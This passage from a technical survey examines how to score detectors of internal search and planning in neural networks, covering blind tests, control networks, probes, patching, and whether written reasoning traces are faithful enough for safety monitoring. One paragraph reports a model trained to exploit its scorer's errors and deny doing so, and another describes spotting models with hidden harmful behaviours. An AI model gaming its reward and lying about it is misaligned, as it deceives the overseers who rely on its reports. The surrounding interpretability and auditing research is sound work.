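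Networks trained on a fixed, unstated goal would make a harder test, but researchers would be less sure of the correct answer. They know which goal the training rewarded, but the network may have learned a different one, as the cheese-seeking agent did. Before scoring a method on such a network, researchers should therefore test the network on problems where the intended goal and the likely alternatives require different moves.

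## Scoring a detector on the whole set of networks

A single control network can expose a particular mistake in a search detector. For example, the detector might flag a network that only memorised its answers. To measure how often a detector is wrong, researchers have to run it on many labelled networks, and whoever runs it shouldn't know the labels.

### The procedure

1. Fix the definition of search, narrow or wide, and decide whether it applies to one forward pass or to the whole written answer.
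2. Label every network under that definition and record how strong the evidence for each label is. Set aside the networks whose label is unsettled.
3. Divide the rest into a tuning set and a test set, keeping networks made by the same recipe together.
4. Use the tuning set to choose the detector's threshold, which is the score above which it reports search. Settle everything else that could change the result too, such as the layers to examine and the problems to run.
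5. Have a colleague give the test networks neutral names and withhold their labels. Run the detector and write down a verdict for each network.
6. Reveal the labels and count the mistakes, separately for searchers and non-searchers.

Each network counts as one case, even if it is tested on a thousand problems, because a detector that mistakes distance in an embedding for search will probably do so on nearly every graph. Adding problems makes the result for that network more precise but does little to predict how the detector will perform on another network. Two checkpoints from one training run are also close to a single case. Even networks with different random seeds may be very similar. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports the same planning mechanism in five Sokoban networks that differ only in their seeds, so the other four would be an easy test for a detector tuned on one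 of them.

Fixing the settings in advance matters most for detectors that use patching, because their results depend on which replacement activations are used, as Seth and colleagues warn. A researcher who tries several replacements on the test networks and reports the best result has tuned the detector on the test set.

Neutral names don't fully hide the labels, since a compiled network is recognisable by its many zero weights and a memoriser by its failure on new graphs. Pairs of similar networks make the test fairer. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti et al., 2025) describes a game in which one team trains two similar models, one with a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team has to identify which one has it. The two models perform almost equally well on harmless data. A search version of the game could pair a searcher with its matched negative control. A detector that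 guessed would identify the searcher in all of five pairs about 3% of the time. The detector should still have to give a separate verdict on each network, because choosing between two networks is easier than judging one by itself, and frontier models don't come with a matched control.

### The networks and their labels

The labels below apply to search within a single forward pass.

| Network | Narrow | Wide | Strength of the ground truth |
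|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer depth-first search, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* | Yes | Yes | Very strong: construction and proof |
| Two-layer depth-first search, same paper | No | No | Very strong: construction and proof |
| Random depth-first search in a hidden tree, Yang and colleagues | No | No | Very strong: construction and proof |
| One-layer tree climber that writes out each step, Yang and colleagues | No | No | Very strong: construction and proof |
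| Tree network, goal up to five edges away, Brinkmann and colleagues | No | Yes | Strong, for edges listed in backward order |
| Tree network, more distant goals | Unsettled | Depends on the problem | Moderate |
| Graph-search network trained on all lookaheads, Saparov and colleagues | Unsettled | Yes | Moderate: reconstruction of single problems |
| Star network that solves three-edge arms, Xu and colleagues | Probably not | Probably | Weak: mostly attention patterns |
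| Star network taught from written traces, Xu and colleagues | Probably not | Probably | Weak: inferred from its training |
| Neighbour picker | No | No | Strong, if its mistakes are other neighbours of the start |
| Memoriser | No | No | Strong, if it fails on renamed graphs |
| Untrained network | No | No | Certain, but an easy control |
| One-layer connectivity networks, Ye and colleagues | No | A matter of degree | Strong: measured from the weights |
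| Two-layer connectivity pair, Ye and colleagues | No | Unsettled | Moderate: theory and behaviour |
| Distance in an embedding, new graph in each prompt, Cohen and colleagues | No | Probably not | Weak: no interventions |
| Distance in an embedding, memorised graph, Khona and colleagues | No | No | Moderate: a simple rule predicts its paths |
| Memorised star, Noroozizadeh and colleagues | Probably not | Probably not | Weak: indirect evidence |
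| Maze networks and TaxiGPT | Unknown | Unknown | None |

Only one of these networks is an established positive control for narrow search, and researchers built it by hand. They could build versions with more layers, but all of them would be built the same way. So nobody can yet estimate how often a detector would miss narrow search in networks that learned it through training.

The wide definition is more practical for a first test because its positive controls include different mechanisms, such as climbing from the goal and merging sets of reachable vertices. The negative controls also vary, although they still lack a pure degree counter. The tree network has two entries, but if a detector gets both wrong, that is only weak evidence of two separate faults.

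### A worked example

Suppose the test set contains 12 networks that search and 12 that use heuristics. Researchers could not assemble that many today from the table without repeating recipes.

| | Flagged as searching | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 12 searchers | 11 | 1 |
| 12 heuristic networks | 4 | 8 |

The detector's sensitivity is the share of searchers that it flags, 11/12 or 92%. Its specificity is the share of heuristic networks that it correctly leaves unflagged, 8/12 or 67%. These figures look respectable, but they don't give the probability that a flagged network searches. That also depends on how common search is among the networks researchers want to examine:

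share of flags that are right = p × sensitivity / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

where p is the share of target networks that search. If p is 10%, then 100 out of 1,000 target networks search, and the detector flags about 92 of them. It also flags a third of the other 900, which is 300 false alarms. Only 92 of the 392 flags are right, or about 23%.

A flag from this detector therefore raises the probability of search from 10% to 23%. The absence of a flag is more informative, because it lowers the probability to about 1.4%. If half of the target networks searched, 73% of the same detector's flags would be right.

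With so few networks, the estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are 62% to nearly 100% for sensitivity and 35% to 90% for specificity. If sensitivity is held at 92%, the share of flags that are correct could be anywhere from 14% to 51% over that range of specificity.

A detector that raises no false alarms on the 12 heuristic networks could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 22%, the upper limit at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.22)¹² is about 5%. At that rate and the same sensitivity, only 32% of its flags would be right when 10% of targets search. Lowering the upper limit to 5% would take 59 heuristic networks without a false alarm, and lowering it to 1% would take 299. Small pathfinding networks need little enough compute to train in such numbers, but finding that many different recipes is much harder.

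These calculations treat the heuristic networks as a random sample of the networks that don't search, which they aren't. Suppose the four false alarms came from the only four networks that navigate by distance in an embedding. The detector would have been wrong about every network of that kind and none of the other eight, and the overall rate of 33% would depend mostly on how many embedding networks the researcher included. The results should therefore list mistakes by type of network as well as in total.

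Combining detectors can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose a researcher has two detectors, each with the sensitivity and specificity above, and flags a network only when both detectors flag it. If their mistakes are independent, the false-alarm rate drops to 11% and the sensitivity to 84%. In that case, if 10% of the target networks search, 46% of the flagged networks do. If the detectors always make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. Two detectors that both rely on patching are probably closer to this case because of the circularity problem.

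### What different detectors can miss

| Detector | What it can miss | What it can wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by lookahead | Search that stops at a fixed depth | Shortcuts that also work at long lookaheads |
| Probe | Steps stored in a form it can't read | Information the network doesn't use, or a route the probe worked out itself |
| Attention patterns | Search that moves information through positions nobody examined | Attention to the right edges without following them |
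| Patching | Search with backup copies of the same information | A memorised answer that affects the output |
| Full reconstruction | Algorithms it wasn't designed to recognise | Steps the network carries out but doesn't use |

Accuracy by lookahead is the easiest detector to run, and the only one in the table that needs no access to the network's activations. It works poorly for networks that write out their search, because they may need little lookahead at each step. For depth-first search, Saparov and colleagues instead vary the backtrack distance. They put B already-visited vertices in one part of the graph and the goal in the other, so the network has to return to an earlier branch. This tests whether the network can resume a search, but can't show which internal steps it uses.

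A network's mistakes also provide a clue. Naming a vertex further along the correct arm suggests that the network traced the path backward and stopped too early. But Xu and colleagues found that such errors made up a smaller share of more capable models' mistakes. They suggest that larger models learn several strategies at once. If so, this clue becomes less useful as models improve.

Patching has the advantage of testing whether information affects the output. The planning detector in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* uses a related intervention. It looks for an internal feature that promotes some later output token, then suppresses that feature. The detector reports planning if the suppression changes the next token, removes the later token from the output, and changes at least one token between them. If the feature has an effect only immediately before the later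 token, the detector reports improvisation.

This detector can also return "can't say", for example when suppression produces nonsense or when the later token already appears in the prompt. On 60 programming tasks, it classified the model as planning in 13 and improvising in 11, and reached neither verdict on the other 36. A scoring test has to count such cases. If a detector flagged five of 12 searchers and abstained on the other seven, its sensitivity would be 100% among its verdicts but 42% overall.

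The rule about tokens in the prompt would also make this detector nearly useless on most pathfinding networks. Their prompts list the edges of a new graph, which includes every vertex, so every later vertex in the answer already appears in the prompt. A network that writes whole paths through a memorised graph would be a better subject, because its prompt contains only the start and the goal.

Full reconstruction gives the most detail, but it needs the same blind test as a simpler detector, because the method Saparov and colleagues used also found path merging on problems the network got wrong.

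### The backtracking ratio

Xu and colleagues' backtracking ratio is simple enough to show how an attention-based detector can go wrong. It is the attention measure already used to check the neighbour picker. It counts only the last token's attention to vertex names in the edge list, added up over all layers:

BR = attention to edges on the path / attention to all edges

On a star with k equal arms, the correct arm contains 1/k of the edges, so evenly spread attention gives a ratio of 1/k. A network that traces back from the goal should have a higher ratio. A detector could therefore flag every network whose ratio is clearly above 1/k, with the margin set on the tuning networks.

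The ratio stayed close to 1/k in the networks that failed on four-edge arms. In the networks that solved three-edge arms, it rose above 1/k when there were more than two arms. With four or five arms, the attention maps also show the trace, with shallower layers attending to the goal and deeper ones to edges nearer the start. But with two arms, the successful network's ratio was only 0.50, so the detector would miss it.

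Xu and colleagues attribute this to the other strategies that two arms allow. A network could follow one arm and, if it doesn't lead to the goal, choose the other by elimination. That would still be search in the wide sense. The detector would also miss breadth-first search with any number of arms, because breadth-first search examines all the arms equally and so produces a ratio near 1/k. A low ratio is therefore evidence against backward tracing at the last position, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of search.

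Alternatively, the two-arm network may trace back from the goal in a way the ratio doesn't detect. Measuring the network taught from written traces, which also solves stars with two arms, could help test this. If its ratio is well above 0.5, the measure can detect backward tracing with two arms, and the two-arm network probably used another strategy. A ratio of about 0.5 would be harder to interpret, because the trace-taught network may have changed its strategy once the written steps were gone.

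The ratio also leaves out attention to the separators between edges, where some networks, such as Stan and Terry, gather each edge. Counting separators would let the ratio detect more searchers, but it could also produce false alarms. Suppose a network that compares edges by distance in an embedding, like the one Cohen and colleagues studied, spent half of its attention on the k edges at the centre of a star and half on the single edge at the goal. Its ratio would be

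1/2 + 1/(2k)

which is 0.6 with five arms, three times the value for even attention, although the network doesn't follow any arm from one end to the other.

In this small collection, the ratio separates most of the successes from the failures, but this doesn't show that it detects search. Accuracy shows which networks solved the task, while the evidence that they trace back comes largely from attention, including the ratio itself. Scoring the ratio properly as a search detector would require labels from a different source.

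### What a probe learns by itself

A probe is also a trained model, so its accuracy depends partly on what the probe itself has learned. A control task measures how much the probe can learn on its own. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the same activations, but with arbitrary labels in place of the real ones.

Suppose a network reads stars with 16 vertex names, and a probe predicts the correct first vertex from its activations. For the control task, the researcher makes a fixed random table that assigns one of the 16 names to each of the 240 pairs of start and goal. These assignments are unrelated to the network's task, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the entries it saw in training. If the probe scores 95% on the real task and 20% on the control task, the activations probably contain the first vertex in a form the probe can read. If it scores 90% on the control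 task, the 95% is much weaker evidence of this.

But a control task doesn't show whether the probe does the pathfinding itself. If the activations contain the edges and the goal, a sufficiently flexible probe could trace the route from them even if the network never does, and still fail the control task, which has no route to trace. The researcher should therefore also train the same probe on the raw prompt and on the activations of an untrained copy of the network. If the probe does equally well there, its success isn't evidence of search in the trained network.

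Another safeguard is to restrict what the probe can compute. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to decode ten moves at once from a language model's activations as it navigates grids, before and after the model reasons in writing. Each of the decoder's queries stands for one step number, and all the queries read from the same activations, which makes the decoder less likely to plan the route itself. However, the labels are the moves the agent made, and a network that follows a simple rule also makes predictable moves. Decoding them would show that the activations predict the route, which may be true whether the network searches or follows such a rule.

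### No blind test so far

No published study appears to have tested a search detector on a mixture of searching and non-searching networks with the labels hidden. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* applies its detector only to models whose algorithm nobody knows. Gupta and colleagues score only how well a method finds the right components.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* compares automatic labels with manual ones inside a Sokoban network. The automatic method labels a channel if its values separate cases with and without some property with an AUC above 0.95, where 1 is perfect. It labeled every channel in one group correctly and three quarters of those in another, and had an F1 score of 73.7% for channels that track the boxes or the agent. This is a useful check on finding the parts of a planner, but every network in the study plans, so the results can't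 show how often the method would report a planner in a network without one.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) ran the closest thing to a blind test. They gave teams of AI agents a trained box-pushing agent and asked whether it forms internal plans. They withheld the findings of an earlier paper on that agent and disabled web access. They had divided those findings into 11 parts beforehand, and the AI agents recovered 8.33 of them on average. The AI agents were better at finding representations of future moves than at changing the plans through interventions, and they missed that the box-pushing agent plans in both directions.

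The earlier paper dates from 2025, so the language models behind the AI agents may have seen its findings in training. That probably doesn't explain most of the result, because other research systems using the same or similar models recovered only 6% to 19%. A more serious limitation is that the study has no box-pushing agent that doesn't plan. A research team that always reported planning would have answered the main question correctly, so the 75.8% measures how fully the AI agents described a planner, not how often they would falsely report planning.

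Blind tests are more advanced for hidden properties other than search. Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to deny doing so, then asked four teams to find its hidden objective without telling them what it was. Three succeeded. This shows that such a blind test is practical, but all four teams examined the same model, so it counts as a single case when estimating an error rate.

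## From small networks to frontier models

A search detector that flags every small network that searches, and no others, has met a necessary condition for use on a frontier model. But it might have succeeded only because the small networks have few layers, a single task and a goal named in the prompt. A bad score is more informative. If a detector mistakes a memorised answer for search in a network with a million parameters, its developers have to explain why it wouldn't make the same mistake in a much larger one. The failure refutes the detector only for that kind of case, though, and only if the test suited the detector. For example, a method that relies on concepts from ordinary language may find none in a network trained only on vertex names.

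There is some reason to expect mechanisms to carry over from small models to larger ones, since Hanna and Ameisen note that the circuits for combining several facts look similar in Gemma-2-2B and in Claude, a vastly larger model. Extrapolating from theory is riskier, because what a transformer could do with the right weights is a poor guide to what it learns in training. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* offers its lookahead formula as an explanation for the depth-dependent limits that other studies observe. For 32 layers, the formula gives about 537 million steps, yet Xu and colleagues found that transformers with up to 32 layers couldn't learn star graphs with four-edge arms.

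### What changes with scale

The most obvious obstacle is compute. The method Saparov and colleagues used to reconstruct path merging would need about eight million times as many forward passes per problem at 100 layers and 10,000 tokens as at six layers and 128 tokens, and each pass would also take far more compute.

Methods that use less compute require preparation. Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters with transcoders, auxiliary networks that replace each MLP with a larger set of features that are easier to interpret. Their experiments take about a day on one large GPU and need three terabytes of disk space. But someone has to train the transcoders first, and few exist for large open models.

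A large model may also plan in some tasks but not others. Qwen-3 14B, for example, outputs "an" in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" partly because features for "accountant" are already active. When Hanna and Ameisen set such features to zero, the model became less likely to output "an". When writing rhyming couplets, the same model showed little sign of shaping a line to suit its final word. They conclude that planning abilities develop piecemeal, with different circuits for different tasks. A detector's result on pathfinding therefore doesn't establish whether a model searches when it writes code or negotiates.

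In most small pathfinding networks, each vertex is a single token with its own vector. Language models often spread a fact over several tokens or features. Qwen-3 models, for example, represent the rhyme "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, and Hanna and Ameisen's automatic rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them. A detector tuned on one-token vertices might similarly find only part of a route.

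The goal may also be missing from the prompt. In a pathfinding test, researchers know which token to look for, but a hidden goal might affect many answers without any single word revealing it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or a particular suggestion, and tracing its causes back through the network. This requires a direction in the activations that represents the action, so researchers must already suspect which actions the goal influences.

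### A planning detector for language models

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, from August 2025, presents a detector designed for language models from the start. It looks for sparse autoencoder features that promote a later word of the answer. To qualify, a feature must also be one whose suppression both removes that word and changes the text leading up to it.

In one of the programming tasks, Gemma-2-2B has to write code that returns a list of pairs sorted by their second element. Its answer contains `key=lambda x: x[1]`. A feature promotes the "1" before the model writes the comma that leads into this expression. When the researchers suppress this feature, the model closes the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the "1" never appears and the program fails its test.

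Testing every feature this way would be impractical. With 26 layers, 16,000 features per layer and 100 tokens, a single prompt has about 42 million combinations of feature and token (the paper gives 4.2 million, apparently by mistake). The detector first looks for a smaller set, typically 20,000 to 30,000, that accounts for at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next token. It then tests related features in groups.

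The researchers also tested a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. Earlier work had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible rhymes before starting the second line. Gemma-2-2B ended its line with "habit", but no set of features met both criteria, so the detector classified the poem as improvised.

Gemma without instruction tuning solved all 11 programming tasks that the detector had classified as improvisation, but only 7 of the 13 classified as planning. In one failure, the model promoted both the correct continuation and a wrong one, and suppressing the wrong one fixed the program. The paper concludes that instruction tuning refines planning more than it creates it. That is plausible, though the planning tasks may be harder.

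In one case where the detector's result was inconclusive, suppression made the model repeat "the" over and over, which doesn't show whether the researchers had removed a plan or just broken the model.

At least one of the positive verdicts is also doubtful. For a task about tetrahedral numbers, the paper traces the plan to write a "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the prompt. In the paper's prompt format, "find" comes before the description of what to find. Information in Gemma flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at "find" can't contain a plan for this particular formula. Suppressing the feature does change the program, but it must do so for another reason. Testing the detector on a network with a known algorithm could show how often it makes this kind of mistake.

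### How its criteria would fare on pathfinding networks

Nobody seems to have run this detector on pathfinding controls, but the known mechanisms suggest what would happen:

| Network | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Path merging, or a star solver that outputs only the first vertex | None | The answer has no later token to plan for |
| Tree network | Can't say | The prompt lists every vertex |
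| Network that has memorised whole routes | Planning | One stored route determines all the later vertices |
| Khona and colleagues' network, which navigates a memorised graph by distance | Probably planning | The goal's vector promotes vertices near the goal and steers every move |

So the detector would give no result on the best positive controls and would probably flag two networks that don't search. These flags might be correct by the detector's own definition, because a memorised route is a kind of plan, but they wouldn't be evidence of search.

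Dropping the rule that excludes words already in the prompt would help only partly. In the example tree with the path 4→8→2→5→9, suppressing the stored 2 while the network is at vertex 4 could make it choose the wrong branch, so that 2 never appears, which would count as planning. But vertex 2 has only one way down, so suppressing the stored 9 there would probably leave the next move unchanged, and the detector would miss a climb that still took place.

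### Conflicting results on rhymes

Several groups have tested whether language models plan their rhymes, and the answer seems to depend on the method. Ma and Rui found that probes at the line break outperformed probes at the first word of the next line by more in larger Gemma-3 models, with the gap rising from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. But their patching test changed the rhyme only in the largest Gemma.

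At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen amplified the features for a different rhyme. The larger Qwen-3 models then switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. The words leading up to it also changed, but not in a way that made the new rhyme easier to reach, so the models had selected a target without preparing for it.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more positive results. It steers 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, by adding the average difference in activations between two conditions. It reports that this works across these models and affects both the target and the words that lead to it.

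The studies use different models, interventions and standards for what counts as preparation, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But without an independent way to know whether a model plans, researchers can't tell which methods are too strict or too lenient. They could apply all the interventions to one small network that writes paths by a known algorithm. This would show which methods miss a plan that is certainly there, though not which language models plan their rhymes.

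### The Sokoban network

A useful intermediate test would be a network more complex than a pathfinding transformer but still well understood. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes one, a recurrent network that plays Sokoban and runs its three layers three times before each move.

The network stores its plan in grids of activations called path channels. A high value on a square in a "right" channel, for example, means a box on that square will later move right. Of the 96 channels in the network's main memory, 59 hold parts of the plan. When the researchers erased what those 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37.

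The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a square or so at a time. When a route hits a wall, a negative value spreads back along it and weakens it, so an alternative can replace it. If a box has two possible routes, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger route remains active. Removing the connections responsible for this suppression left both routes active.

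Under the narrow definition of search, this makes the network a good candidate for a positive control produced by training. Taufeeque and colleagues had earlier found no sign that it held several plans at once, so a failure to find alternatives is weak evidence that a network has none. It compares routes in an odd way, though. When the researchers gave it two partial routes, each two squares short of the target, it chose the one with 13 steps over the one with seven. It normally finds short routes only because they tend to connect first.

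The explanation is still incomplete. The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the channels. They don't know what makes the network switch from one box to another and back, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its plan. They also studied only one architecture and one game, and a transformer might learn something different. Even so, if a detector misses the competing routes in this network, there is little reason to trust it to find them in a frontier model.

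### A language model trained on the same mazes

Fine-tuning a pretrained language model on graph problems keeps the task simple while adding most of the complications of a large model. The model has billions of parameters, has been trained on many other things and may need several tokens to write one coordinate. Researchers could also fine-tune copies of the same model on different data, so that one memorises, one learns a planted shortcut and one has to solve new graphs. These copies would be harder to tell apart than small networks with different architectures.

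The labels would be less certain. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model whose mistakes suggest that it traces back from the goal, but nobody has reconstructed its computation. Fine-tuning may also only bring out a method that a model learned in pretraining. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes with only the correct paths as answers. Its accuracy on new mazes of the same kind rose from 1.3% to 99.7%, and they suspect the model had encountered such puzzles before fine-tuning.

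Tic-tac-toe offers the same kind of test and is small enough to list every position and its best moves. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach the game to language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In the best model, the internal features that best separated positions tracked facts visible in the prompt, such as whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. The model represented threats and forced wins much more weakly. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models had learned to make better use of the prompt but had not developed strategic reasoning.

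This is reasonable evidence that strategy doesn't dominate the representation, but a small part of the activations could still carry out a search. The models also chose matching moves on rotated or mirrored boards only about 57% of the time, but even a perfect player might not choose matching moves, because tic-tac-toe positions often have several equally good ones. Researchers would need to know how the models pick their moves before using them as negative controls.

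### Search written out as text

Frontier models can also search by writing out a long chain of reasoning, with each forward pass adding a step. A detector that examines one pass at a time could correctly find no search in any single pass even though the system as a whole searches. Reading the text could be an easy way to detect this search, but only if the written steps are the ones that produce the answer.

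Mazes allow a fairly strict test, because a program can check every step. *Beyond A* (2024) trained transformers to write out a run of the pathfinding algorithm A* before giving the path. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is an estimate of the distance left. Here h is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the cell and the goal. If the start is (1,3) and the goal is (2,5), the neighbouring cell (1,4) has g = 1 and h = 2, so f = 3. The trace has one entry when a cell joins the list and another when the algorithm explores it.

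Valmeekam and colleagues trained transformers with 380 million parameters on such traces for 30×30 mazes. They trained others on swapped traces, pairing each maze with its own correct path but a different maze's trace. They repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, using traces in plain English. All the models trained on mazes without loops, made by Wilson's algorithm. The table gives the share of correct paths.

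| Model and test mazes | Trained on answers only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, same kind of maze | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| From scratch, mazes with long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| From scratch, open caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, same kind of maze | 99.7% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes with long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
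| Qwen3-8B, open caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

In the models trained from scratch, swapped traces helped as much as correct ones, although none of the traces these models wrote was valid for the maze in the prompt. So the traces can't be a record of how the models found the path. Writing them helped in some other way, perhaps by giving the network more forward passes to compute in, but what it computed is unknown.

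The models trained on correct traces are harder to judge. On the kind of maze they had trained on, 97.7% of their correct paths followed a valid trace, even though one wrong step in a trace of thousands of tokens makes it invalid. But across all the test mazes, about 8% of the outputs contained a valid A* trace followed by a path that didn't match it. In a model trained on mazes with loops, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered the share of correct paths with valid traces from 81.1% to 43.4%.

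Swapped traces gave Qwen3-8B no clear benefit over training on answers alone, while correct traces raised its accuracy on the long corridors from 78.2% to 99.3%. The content of the traces seems to have mattered more in this pretrained model, which is closer to a frontier model, than in the others. Valmeekam and colleagues nevertheless consider the Qwen results largely consistent with the rest.

The content of the traces also seems to matter in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues, 2025), which trained three-layer transformers to find the path with the lowest total weight through a weighted graph. Some traces went through the graph efficiently, one layer of vertices at a time. Others followed one branch to its end and had to revise earlier results, which made them about 75% longer. With the same total number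 of training tokens, the inefficient traces led to better answers on new graphs.

The inefficient traces seem to have been easier to learn because each step continued from the last. Their extra length wasn't the reason, since writing every step of the efficient trace twice made the answers slightly worse. In these models, the written steps and the answers improved together. During a sudden drop in the training loss, the share of steps with the right cost for their path rose from 33% to 97%. This is only a correlation, and Alberghi and colleagues leave the internal mechanism to future work. Their result means that backtracking in a model's text may reflect the style of its training examples more than the difficulty of the problem.

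Trace length can also be misleading. Models trained on Wilson mazes produced longer traces for harder mazes when solving new Wilson mazes, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between trace length and difficulty. On mazes with loops, the correlation was 0.02.

A direct test would be to change a trace halfway through and check whether the final path follows the change. The two-layer depth-first search in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* should pass, since its next move depends on the vertices already in the trace, so it would make a good positive control for a monitor that reads written reasoning. A model trained on swapped traces could serve as the negative control, labeled "the trace doesn't record the computation" because the model may still search internally. A program that checks the trace against the maze would detect this model immediately. A model that writes valid traces but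 doesn't use them to find the final path would be a harder control.

Valmeekam and colleagues argue that these results cast doubt on using written reasoning to monitor models for safety. *Position* (2025), from the same group, objects more generally to treating intermediate tokens as thoughts. The group's experiments show that a trace can't be trusted just because it looks plausible, but they don't show that frontier models' reasoning is usually disconnected from their answers. The Qwen3-8B results give some reason to expect a closer connection in those models.

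### How close the tests have come

The language models in these studies of internal planning are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The largest is Llama-3.1-70B, and the closest to a commercial frontier system is Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nagar and Tan's study is from October 2026, but its largest model has 1.5 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, which could handle arms of five to seven edges without written reasoning, but they measured only its answers.

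This work has therefore not tested current frontier models. Outside researchers can't examine the activations of a closed model, so its developer would have to run the detector or give them access. The developer could first fine-tune copies of the model on pathfinding data with planted shortcuts. This would test the detector on known cases at full scale before anyone relied on its results for the model's ordinary behaviour.
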